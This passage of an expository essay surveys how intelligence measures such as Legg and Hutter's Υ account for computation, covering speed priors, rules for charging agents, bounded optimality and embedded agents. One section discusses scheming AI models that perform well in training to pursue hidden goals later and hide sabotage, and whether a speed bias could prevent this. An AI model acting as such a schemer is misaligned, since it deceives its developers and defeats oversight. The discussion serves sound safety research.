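where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The theorem requires that some program can estimate the probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

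Suppose a biased coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the predictors guess a million tosses. The informed predictor always guesses heads and makes about 200,000 errors. If D is 20, the variant makes at most about 4,040 more. If the sequence is deterministic, the informed predictor makes no errors, so L is 0, and the variant's errors grow only with the logarithm of n. Solomonoff's predictor does slightly better, because its total squared error stays finite however long the sequence runs.

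For Schmidhuber's original prior, Filan and colleagues could prove such a result only for deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time. The double charge for length blocks a more general proof. A program that prints a particular run of 1,000 fair coin tosses normally has to contain about 1,000 bits to specify the run. The variant charges for those bits once, so its weight for the run stays close to the true probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The original charges for them twice, so the known lower bound on its weight is only about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and the gap widens with every toss. Filan and colleagues suspect that the original prior lacks the variant's guarantee for random sequences, but leave the question open. This may not matter to someone who shares Schmidhuber's view that nothing is truly random, but the variant is the safer choice for an environment that involves chance, such as the Two Coins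 Game.

### Computable is far from practical

The variant's better guarantees come at a price, because it takes much longer to compute:

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | about 2^(−2l)/t | 2⁻ˡ/t |
| Proven to predict | deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | any process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time |
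| Computation time for any string of n bits | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Computation time on sequences computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ, and doubly exponential time like 2^(2ⁿ). These are upper limits, from running FAST for enough phases to collect nearly all of a string's weight. With Schmidhuber's prior, the weight remaining after k phases is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A typical n-bit string can have a weight as low as about 2^(−2n), so FAST may need slightly more than 2n phases. For a 100-bit string, that means more than 10⁶⁰ steps.

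The variant gives more weight to long programs, which makes the calculation much slower. By the end of phase k, FAST has not tried any of the 2^(k+1) strings of k + 1 bits, which together might still add as much as 1/(k + 1) to the weight. The remaining weight therefore shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of phases, while each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before. Finding the weight of a typical 10-bit string to within 10% may take this method more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps.

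Both priors are easier to compute on sequences that have a fast program, since those sequences have more weight and FAST can stop sooner. But even the polynomial time in the table includes a constant factor of about 2^(2l), where l is the length of the fast program. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10⁶⁰.

Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time on all strings, even approximately, though a better algorithm might still reduce these times. Suppose an algorithm could compute the variant in polynomial time. We could then build, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which each bit is the one less likely under the prior. By the main theorem, the predictor should make few errors on this sequence, but it gets every bit wrong. This contradiction rules out such an algorithm, and a similar argument covers Schmidhuber's prior.

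A predictor that learns every sequence computable within certain limits must itself exceed those limits. Otherwise, someone could use it to compute, within the same limits, a sequence that it fails to learn. Solomonoff's predictor, which learns every computable sequence, is uncomputable. The speed priors learn sequences computable in polynomial time, but need more than polynomial time themselves.

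### The speed-prior version of Υ

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed to bring running time into universal intelligence. One option they suggested was to restate the measure with the speed prior. For their own measure, they replaced the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment with

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

where l(μ) is the length of a description of the environment and τ(μ) is the expected time to compute one episode, meaning one complete run from start to finish. With these costs, Υ becomes

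Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−l(μ)) / τ(μ) · V(π, μ)

This is Levin's trade-off, which charges for length once, as the variant by Filan and colleagues does. Schaul and colleagues note that many other trade-offs are possible. They also do not require the shortest description, which nobody could identify in general. If an environment has several descriptions, each adds to its weight.

Charging environments for computation time makes the score possible to approximate. All environments that take more than T steps have a combined weight of at most 1/T, so leaving them out changes the score by at most 1/T. Only finitely many environments remain, because reading a program of more than T bits takes more than T steps. The T-step deadline also means we don't have to wait for programs that never respond. With the original weights, we can't rely on such a deadline, because a short program that is still running might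 respond later and have a large weight.

The finite number of environments can still be enormous, so Schaul and colleagues propose sampling. A tester draws environments at random in proportion to their weights, runs the agent in each and averages its rewards. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard error after 10,000 environments is at most 0.005, however many environments there are. Sampling requires a computable agent and episodes that end, and Schaul and colleagues assume both. Practical tests with time-limited environments are also based on sampling.

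The new weights can reverse the ranking of agents. Suppose one agent earns the full reward in the opening example's slow environment and nothing in the fast one, while another does the opposite. If we count only these two environments, the first agent's score is 32,768 times the second's under the original measure, but the second agent leads by the same factor under the speed-prior version.

Environments with slow, careful opponents lose the most weight. If perfect play at Go by exhaustive search takes 10¹⁷⁰ steps, for example, counting computation time adds 565 bits to the complexity of an environment whose opponent plays this way. All environments that take more than a million steps can together add no more than a millionth to an agent's score. Υ was already open to the objection that a few short programs dominate it, and in this version the dominant programs are also fast.

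Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. A tester who has to simulate every environment has good reason to prefer fast ones, but the measure is harder to defend as a forecast of success in the real world. A city is extremely slow to simulate in detail, but the people who live in it don't have to wait for a simulation. Schmidhuber's hypothesis that the universe is computed with limited computing resources would justify giving such environments less weight. Without that hypothesis, their slowness seems to be a problem for the tester, not a reason to give them less weight.

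The score also becomes more sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Changing machines shifts K by at most a constant, but it can multiply the number of steps by a factor that grows with the length of the run, so no single constant bounds the change in the time charge. Schmidhuber recommends a Turing machine with several tapes because a single tape can square the running time. An environment that takes 2⁴⁰ steps with several tapes may take 2⁸⁰ with one, which adds 40 bits to its charge, while the charge for one that takes 2¹⁰ steps rises by at most 10 bits.

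### A slow agent pays nothing

None of this penalises an agent for being slow. The value V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward, whether it chooses each action in a microsecond or in a thousand years. Two agents with the same policy get the same score, as they do under the original Υ. Some environments take longer to compute when the agent does certain things, such as jumping into simulated water, so Schaul and colleagues calculate τ(μ) with an agent that acts at random. This gives each environment the same weight for every agent.

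Charging environments for computation time is separate from charging the agent for it, as the agent AIS shows. Schmidhuber obtained AIS by replacing the universal prior in AIXI with the speed prior, which gives more weight to environments that can be computed quickly. A program can approximate AIS's predictions to any chosen accuracy, which is impossible for AIXI. But AIS has to compute a speed prior and then plan ahead, so it is likely to be far slower than the environments it favours. If the measure uses the same weights as the agent, AIS gets the highest score for the same reason that AIXI does under the original Υ, and the time AIS spends computing does not lower that score. Schaul and colleagues recognise this and treat the agent's computation time separately, as something to include in the definition of intelligence itself.

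### A speed bias as a guard against deception

AI safety researchers have also considered using a preference for speed to avoid deceptive models. Training a neural network selects one of the many models that would perform well, and they worry that it might select one that behaves well in training because this helps it to gain influence later, when it can pursue a different goal. Deception takes extra reasoning, and therefore time, so a strong bias toward fast models might leave no computation to spare for it. Here the charge for time falls on the candidate models, which are agents, and its purpose is to influence which model training produces, not to measure how intelligent that model is.

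In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the extra reasoning that a deceptive model, or schemer, would have to do. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. This extra reasoning means that a bias toward speed works against schemers. But a bias toward simplicity might favour them, because almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to perform well, so its goal can be simpler than the one its developers intended.

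Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation that scheming requires with the simplicity gained from a schemer's goal. If a model performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, scheming uses about 0.1% of its computation. If the model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training sets, he estimates that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of them. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, but that both may be too small to matter compared with details such as when training stops.

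The actual speed prior would give the opposite answer. Under Levin's exchange rate, 0.1% more time adds a penalty of log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits, so shortening the program by one bit would outweigh it. A simpler goal that saved a million parameters would save far more than one bit. A time penalty would therefore have to be much harsher than the speed prior's to work against schemers. But a harsh penalty also removes useful reasoning, and Carlsmith notes that some of the proposed measures come close to using less capable models.

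A penalty on only the longest computation leaves a model with spare time on easy inputs. If the hardest input takes 1,000 steps and an easy one takes 100, the model can use the other 900 steps for something else. A penalty on average time reduces this spare time, although a model with a memory could still spread its reasoning over many inputs.

A deeper objection concerns models that learn while they run. It models solutions as circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates, and treats the smallest circuit that performs well enough as the one that uses the least computation. Suppose the tasks are as varied as "classify this image, given these training examples". A circuit that stored a separate answer for every task would be enormous, so the smallest one probably contains a learning procedure that searches for a good policy and then runs it. The pressure to save computation then applies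 to the search but not to the policy it finds. The search might look for simple policies that score well, even if they use more computation than necessary, and one of those could be deceptive.

A short proof extends this from a collection of tasks to a single task. The proof assumes that the smallest circuit with a certain average score finds a deceptive policy on at least one task in the collection. It then combines the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them at random. The expected score on the large task equals the average over the collection, so the same circuit is the smallest that reaches that score, and it still behaves deceptively on some inputs.

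The proof is sound, but it assumes the most disputed claim, that efficient learning sometimes leads to deception. The proof does not depend on what deception is, so it would work equally well for any other behaviour. It therefore does not show that fast models are likely to be deceptive, but it undermines the hope that a speed bias alone could guarantee honesty, especially since modern AI systems learn from examples in their input.

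*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists speed as one of several influences on what training produces. A bias towards speed may favour models that seek reward directly over schemers, because direct reward-seekers can skip reasoning about why reward is useful. It may also favour a patchwork of context-specific habits over both. But a schemer could also use fast habits and reason about its long-term goal only occasionally. Even if a speed bias eliminated schemers, a model that seeks reward or follows habits might not want what its developers intended.

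Recent experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that less thinking means less deception. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the person praised a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. When they answered immediately, they preferred the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

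Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, regenerating the answer or adding random noise to the model's internal activity changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The written reasoning does not fully explain the effect. When another model predicted the final choice from the reasoning alone, it was right about 97% of the time if the choice was honest, but only about 53% if it was deceptive. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of the model's internal states, so that further reasoning tends to lead there.

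These experiments do not test the proposal directly. The models advised people on everyday dilemmas and had no hidden goal to protect. The experiments also varied how long a trained model reasoned, not how strongly training favoured speed. A model scheming to protect a hidden goal might still need extra time. But the deceptive answers in these dilemmas needed no written reasoning, and cutting a model's thinking time could make such answers more common.

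## Charging the agent for its own computation

The speed prior does not charge the agent for its own computation, and doing so requires changing what the measure scores. Υ scores a policy, which has no running time or memory use of its own. These depend on the program that carries out the policy and the machine it runs on, and many different programs can carry out the same policy.

Two programs play the Two Coins Game. One counts how often 0, 1 and 2 heads have come up and guesses the most common result. The other looks up its guess in a table with an entry for every possible sequence of results. For 100 rounds, the table needs about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ entries, and even at one silicon atom per entry it would have about a sixth of the Moon's mass. If the table contains the first program's guesses, the two programs play identically, so they have the same value V in this game.

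### Why thinking time is free

The agent and the environment take turns, so after each observation and reward, nothing happens until the agent acts. The agent's computation happens outside the environment, so it can't use up the environment's time, energy or space. Legg and Hutter even allow the agent to be an uncomputable function or a person pushing buttons. In their informal description of the Two Coins Game, the player has to guess before the coins settle, which allows a second or so. The formal version drops this deadline, and its probabilities for the next result and reward depend on the player's guess, not on how long it took.

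An agent can therefore score highly even if it could never act in practice. AIXI is the extreme case. Orseau and Ring (2012) note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that although no agent scores higher than AIXI, a real agent built to its specification would compute forever without acting.

Υ penalises slow learners because they miss rewards while they learn, and Legg and Hutter suggest calling a fast learner "data efficient". But Υ doesn't penalise computation time, so a player could think about each toss for a century without lowering its score.

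In their replies to critics, Legg and Hutter accept this. They "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient or extremely wasteful, like the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up every answer in a huge table. David Dowe and Alan Hájek had proposed to exclude such tables from the Turing test by requiring a compressed representation of the subject matter, which in effect penalises memory use.

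Legg and Hutter also appeal to intuition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They object to W. D. Smith's definition, which admits only problems solvable in polynomial time, because an agent that could also solve harder ones would surely be more intelligent.

The example of the rat is a good argument against dividing performance by brain size, which would score the rat hundreds of times above us, but not against every kind of charge. A limit on brain size that both the rat and the human meet would give them equal scores, which is the result Legg and Hutter want.

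### Four ways to charge

Suppose system A scores 0.30 and uses 1,000 units of computation, while system B scores 0.20 and uses 1 unit. A unit can be any fixed amount, such as an hour on a particular machine. To account for the difference in computation, an evaluator can divide each score by the resources used, subtract a penalty for them, set a limit on them, or report the whole curve of performance against resources.

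Division gives A 0.0003 per unit and B 0.20, so B wins by a factor of almost 700. But a device that does almost nothing can win by far more. If it always gives the same output, scores 0.05 and uses 0.0001 units, its ratio is 500. Because its Υ is positive, that ratio grows without limit as its computation approaches zero. Schaul and colleagues call this way of charging "seriously flawed" for a related reason. A "hyperactive" agent can act at random and extremely fast, which multiplies a low reward by a large number.

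One could count only the score above what an inert device gets. This removes the inert device's advantage, but it makes the ranking depend on the baseline. If an inert device would score 0.20, the same as B, then B's score above the baseline is zero and A ranks higher. A device slightly better than inert can also still get a high ratio. If it scores 0.001 above the baseline using a millionth of a unit of computation, its ratio is 1,000.

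Subtracting computation from a score requires a price per unit, λ. A's net score is then 0.30 − 1,000λ and B's is 0.20 − λ. A wins if λ is below 0.10/999, or about 0.0001, and B wins above that. The constant device does not overtake B until the price reaches about 0.15, so a system can't win just by using little computation unless the price is very high. Russell and Subramanian recount the idea's long history in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). The statistician I. J. Good wanted to maximise expected utility after allowing for the costs of deliberation, and the economist Herbert Simon wanted the best decision "net of computational costs". The price can come from an electricity bill if the score is in dollars, but there is no natural exchange rate between computation and a score from 0 to 1.

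With a budget of 10 units, B and the constant device fit but A does not, and B scores highest. Raising the budget to 1,000 units allows A as well, and A then scores highest.

| Rule | A | B | Constant device | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 500 | constant device |
| Subtraction at 0.00005 per unit | 0.25 | 0.19995 | 0.05 | A |
| Subtraction at 0.0002 per unit | 0.10 | 0.1998 | 0.05 | B |
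| Budget of 10 units | cannot finish | 0.20 | 0.05 | B |
| Budget of 1,000 units | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | A |

A system can also win under some budgets without winning at any price. Suppose a system D scores 0.22 with 500 units. It wins under any budget from 500 to 999 units, but it doesn't win at any price, because it beats B only at prices below about 0.00004 and beats A only at prices above 0.00016.

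The fourth option is to report a curve of how well each system does at every level of resources and leave the choice to the reader. The curve contains everything the other rules use. One system is better outright if it does at least as well at every level and better at some, but A and B each do better at some levels, so the curve doesn't rank them. The reader can also fix a level of performance and compare the resources each system needs to reach it. Genewein and colleagues measure progress in algorithms this way, with computation as the resource. B needs a thousandth of A's computation to reach 0.20, but only A reaches 0.25.

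To get a single number from the curve, we have to weight the budgets. Schaul and colleagues propose running half of the tests with a basic budget, a quarter with twice as much, an eighth with four times as much, and so on. If the basic budget is 1 unit, B can run in every test and averages 0.20. A can run only in tests with 1,024 units or more, which are about one in 1,024, so it averages about 0.0003, the same figure that division gave. For systems whose score stays the same once they have enough computation, the schedule therefore amounts to division with a minimum charge. This improves on plain division because a device gains nothing by using less than the basic budget, but large computations still count for very little.

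### "Efficient cross-domain optimization"

Yudkowsky proposed the best-known definition based on division in October 2008. He described intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and measured efficiency by dividing the bits of optimisation power by the resources used. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, bees and beavers. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which works across many domains but has to try out its designs on living things. Yudkowsky expected that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would far surpass biology. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) adopts Yudkowsky's phrase for general intelligence.

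Dividing bits of optimisation by the computation used is a poor way to charge for that computation, because the bits from a blind search grow only logarithmically with the number of tries. A thousand tries achieve about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try, while a million achieve about 20 bits, or 0.00002 per try. A single random draw from a large set of outcomes already averages about 1.4 bits, so this ratio would rank a searcher that draws once and stops as the most efficient.

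Yudkowsky gave a counterexample of his own, in which one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries to go from 40 bits to 80, which supports his view.

Hanson said that dividing by resources made little sense and recommended production functions, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. They can show how much output rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose a system scores 0.10 with 1 unit of computation, 0.20 with 10 and 0.30 with 100. The same system's ratio of score to computation is then 0.1, 0.02 or 0.003, depending on how much computation it uses. A production function describes all three points. Hanson admitted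 that it would be hard to group diverse tasks and inputs into a few quantities, and to decide which inputs or features count as "intelligence".

Yudkowsky replied that a mind's inputs and outputs are not interchangeable the way tonnes of steel are. An essay may draw on a thousand memories, and its writer can't swap one memory for another, or one sentence for another. Market prices would put everything on a common scale, but people have to set those prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will value things badly. Creative minds also find routes to a goal that were not in the production diagram. He doubted that dividing extra output by extra input was much less naive than dividing total output by total input.

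But he conceded that division was mostly a way of telling people to pay attention to resources, and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This ordering compares curves, and a production function is also a curve, so he and Hanson were closer than the exchange suggests. They still disagreed about whether anyone could label the axes. Another participant asked whether a person with ten times the memory would think better or be overwhelmed, and whether a person with half the computing resources could function at all. If minds differ in how they respond to such changes, their curves will often cross, and a partial ordering will not rank those minds.

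Another objection was that efficiency is not power. In ordinary English, a supercomputer that thinks like a child in third grade is more intelligent than a phone that thinks like a child in second grade using a thousandth of the resources. Similarly, an IQ test limits time and forbids calculators but makes no allowance for brain size, and entrants in computer Go contests could bring their own hardware but got no extra credit for using a slow machine.

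Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. He kept "optimization power" as the term for raw impact, and he noted that when two equally intelligent opponents have different resources, the one with more usually wins. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology. But the two quantities measure different things, and someone who wants to know what a machine could do to an opponent needs its optimization power, not the ratio of that power to the resources it uses.

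Another difficulty is that something is a resource only relative to a goal. One participant defined a resource as anything that could serve several goals but, once used for one, is no longer available for the others. It follows that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. If an agent ultimately cares about saving energy, its utility already includes the energy it used, and dividing by energy would count it twice. If it doesn't care, its own goals give no reason to count the energy. Another reader suspected that defining intelligence in terms of resources is circular, because what counts as a resource may already depend on intelligence. The energy in an atomic nucleus, for example, is useful only to a system clever enough to extract it.

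Yudkowsky's remarks on computing power offer a partial answer. On modern computers, processing time is interchangeable between tasks, so the number of operations is a reasonable common measure of the resources used by two programs on the same machine. He cited AI researcher Steve Omohundro's principle that a well-designed agent would divide its computing time so that it could gain nothing by moving a little from one task to another. One more unit of computing time would then add the same utility to any task, and the subtraction rule could deduct that amount for each unit used. But an outside observer can't easily verify that the agent is well designed. If a mind gives up two units of processing for one of memory, memory may be worth twice as much to it, or it may be bad at using processors.

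### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian give the agent a budget for computation. They reject perfect rationality, which requires an agent to always choose the action with the highest expected utility, because choosing takes time and no real agent can meet this standard in a complicated environment. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually find the action that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program could meet it and still be 10⁵⁰ times too slow.

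Good's proposal, to count the cost of deliberation, runs into a regress. The agent has to work out which computations are worth doing, and this takes computation too. Often it is a harder problem than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing whole programs. A designer chooses the program once, and the program need not justify each of its computations as it runs. For a machine M and an environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

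l* = the program l, among all those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V is again the value, but now it depends on the machine. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, and the program produces a null action while it is still computing. A slow program therefore misses opportunities, which lowers its value, so the formula doesn't need a separate penalty for computation.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with a mail-sorting machine. Suppose one program reads 90% of addresses correctly in 0.1 seconds and another reads 99% in 1 second. Half of the letters must be read within 0.5 seconds and the rest within 2 seconds, and the machine has no information about which deadline applies to a given letter. The fast program sorts 90% of the letters correctly. The slow one sorts only 49.5%, because it misses every short deadline. A program that runs the fast method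 first and then the slow one sorts 94.5%. The best program can thus be a combination of simpler ones, and Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best decision procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

A budget can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would gain from cooperating. When players with unlimited computation play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Abraham Neyman proved that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

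Finding the exact optimum is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if, given a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. They also construct programs with this property for every kind of time pressure. A program can handle an unknown deadline by running versions designed for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more seconds in turn. If the deadline comes after the first second, the longest version that finished was designed for more than a quarter of the elapsed time. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

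Bounded optimality was meant as a goal for designers, but V(l, M, E) also scores any program l running on a machine M. The score can therefore be used to compare two programs on the same machine, or two machines running the same program. Υ scores only the policy, so it doesn't permit either comparison.

Orseau and Ring combine this with Legg and Hutter's measure. They give the agent a fixed number of computation steps per cycle and a fixed amount of memory, which must also hold its program. In each cycle the program outputs an action and the program that will run in the next cycle, so the agent can rewrite itself within the limits. If the program exceeds them, default values replace its output. Unlike AIXI, the best agent under these rules can actually run, but its definition is still uncomputable and gives no method for finding the agent.

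### Dividing by effort, knowledge or power

Goertzel built division into a formula. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* introduces "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which charges for the computational resources an agent uses to pursue each goal. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* combines time, memory and energy into a single number Q. Leaving out the time-scales of the goals, the score is

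Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · η(Q)/Q · V(π, μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units in pursuing the goal. The sum covers all environments, goals and amounts of resources.

Because the formula divides the agent's result on each goal by the computation used on that goal, hard goals add very little to the overall score. Suppose an agent has two goals of equal weight and scores 0.5 on each, using 1 unit of computation on the easy goal and 1,000 on the hard one. Its overall score is 0.25025, and giving up the hard goal would lower it only to 0.25.

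The formula also multiplies the agent's average success by its average value of 1/Q, even if the agent never succeeds in the runs where it uses few resources. Suppose an agent gives up after 1 unit in half its runs, with a success of 0, and works for 1,000 units in the other half, with a success of 1. Its average success is 0.5 and its average value of 1/Q is about 0.5, so it scores 0.25. Dividing success by Q in each run and then averaging would give it 0.0005. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating low use of time, space and energy as separate objectives to balance against the agent's other goals. This avoids both problems and is close to reporting the whole curve.

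François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead divides a system's credit for learning a task by the sum of its relevant prior knowledge and its experience of the task. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A system gets credit for reaching a chosen level of skill, and more credit if the task demands more than its training covered. The division is meant to stop developers from getting a high score through built-in solutions or endless practice. A device that does nothing needs no practice, but it gains little from this because it still has to reach the chosen level of skill.

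Υ already charges an agent for experience, through missed rewards, but not for knowledge the agent started with. Chollet's measure charges for both. It doesn't charge for computation, although he mentions computation, time and energy as resources that other versions could include. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 100 games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure, even if it computed for a year between games.

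A third version charges for energy. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power consumption by its intelligence, so lower is better. He replaces Υ with a weighted score over a finite list of tasks. The energy side rests on Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that erases 10²⁰ bits a second needs at least 0.3 watts. Perrier's main result is

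watts per intelligence ≥ c · F / (α · τ)

where c is Landauer's minimum, F is the factor by which the hardware exceeds it, τ is the duration of the computation, and α is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. If the same neural network runs on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a brain-inspired chip that updates only active units, its score may be the same on each while F differs. Once the hardware is as good as physics allows, only a better algorithm, with a higher α, can lower the bound.

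The bound depends on Perrier's assumption that intelligence is at most α times the number of irreversible operations. He argues that planning involves comparing possible futures and discarding most of them, and that discarding information is irreversible. This is plausible, but he offers no value of α that holds for all systems. If α is just what one system achieves per operation, the bound only restates that system's watts per intelligence. Comparisons of watts per intelligence are also fair only over a fixed period, because a machine that takes twice as long to do the same tasks with the same energy uses half the watts.

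A second theorem by Perrier relates intelligence per watt to how improbable and complex a system's change of state is. Its proof assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of bits erased, and that energy is at least proportional to that number. Dividing intelligence by energy cancels the number of bits and gives the first bound again.

*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) separates the hardware that runs a system from the hardware that trains, compiles or repairs it, since the two may differ greatly in efficiency. This distinction can determine how two systems compare. If training takes a gigawatt-hour and each task takes one watt-hour, training accounts for most of the energy used until the system has done a billion tasks.

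### A price for each bit of choice

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs* (2013) develops the subtraction rule. An agent starts with default probabilities p₀ over its options and ends with new probabilities p. It pays for the change, which Ortega and Braun measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. With a price of λ per bit, the agent maximises

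F(p) = Σ p(x) · U(x) − λ · D(p‖p₀)

F is called a free energy because it has the same form as a quantity in thermodynamics. The agent does best by choosing each option x with probability proportional to p₀(x) · 2^(U(x)/λ). It almost always picks the best option when λ, the charge per bit, is small, and stays close to its default p₀ when λ is large.

Suppose there are eight equally likely options, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. Always picking the good option takes 3 bits. With a charge of 0.1 per bit, the best policy picks it 99.3% of the time and nets about 0.70, compared with 0.125 for choosing at random. With a charge of 1 per bit, always picking the good option would net −2, and the best policy picks it only 22% of the time.

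This is an elegant account of why a limited agent might choose imperfectly, but it doesn't charge for the steps an agent actually takes. In this formula, the charge for finding the secret string of 40 binary digits, for example, is 40 bits whether the searcher guesses blindly or uses feedback. The number of bits tracks the logarithm of the effort when an agent draws options blindly from its default, but overstates it when the agent has a better method.

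### Agents that the environment computes

All the proposals so far treat the agent's computation as separate from the environment. But a real computer occupies space, draws power and can break, and people can alter its memory. Orseau and Ring remove the separation in two stages. First they move the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can then read and change both, although an unlimited computer outside the environment still runs the program. Then, in what they call space-time embedded intelligence, the environment also runs the program.

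The agent is then just a part of the environment, and its value depends on the sequence h of states that this part has gone through:

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)], summed over all possible next states π

ρ(π | h) is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π next, u is the utility of the longer sequence hπ, and γ is the weight on that moment in time. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value. The only explicit limit is on the length of that program, which represents how many bits the programmers are willing to write. No limit on computation time is necessary, because the environment determines how much the agent can do.

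Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. An agent that computes for too long before it dodges will be hit, so slow thinking can reduce its utility even though the formula includes no penalty for computation or limit on it.

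This version charges for computation in the most realistic way but is the hardest to use. Hibbard observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the framework provides no method for calculating ρ, and quotes Orseau and Ring's admission that "we greatly lack insight into" it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that the framework seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. An agent that can rewrite itself also has to reason about its successors. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presents Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's result that, in one logical model, naive ways of reasoning about successors can let an agent put off an important task forever.

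Work from 2025 on universal agents inside their environments mostly addresses how an agent can predict a world that contains itself, rather than how to charge it for computation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent forms beliefs about whole universes, including its own future actions, and gives more weight to universes with short descriptions. Since the agent is part of the universe, a more complicated agent makes the description longer. The weights therefore penalise the agent's complexity, but not its running time. The construction relies on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let agents reason consistently about one another. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that an earlier version of AIXI with such an oracle still models intelligence with unlimited computation.

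*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) is closer to Orseau and Ring. Its environment can simulate any algorithm and carries out each step of the agent's computation by changing its own state, so the agent's thinking takes up some of the environment's activity. The environment is also the reference machine for measuring the complexity of the agent's behaviour. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine, but the same behaviour can have different complexities in different environments.

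## Tests built on these definitions

Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition and left building a workable test for later. Such a test has to use a sample of environments instead of the infinite set, something computable instead of K, and finite runs instead of endless interaction. Each replacement changes what the test measures, and test designers have treated time and computation in very different ways.

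### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, introduced a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It draws environment programs at random, runs the agent in each, and averages the results:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ (reward that π earns in program pᵢ), summed over N sampled programs

Each program's bits are chosen by coin flips, so short programs come up more often and the formula contains no weights. Nobody has to calculate K either, since every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's chance of being drawn. An earlier test did calculate complexities, which meant running over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a program 15 symbols long.

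The reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. Its eight symbols move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read an input, write an output, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness chose it because random programs are easy to generate in it. They expected a simple machine to favour small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would be closer to the real world but much harder to develop.

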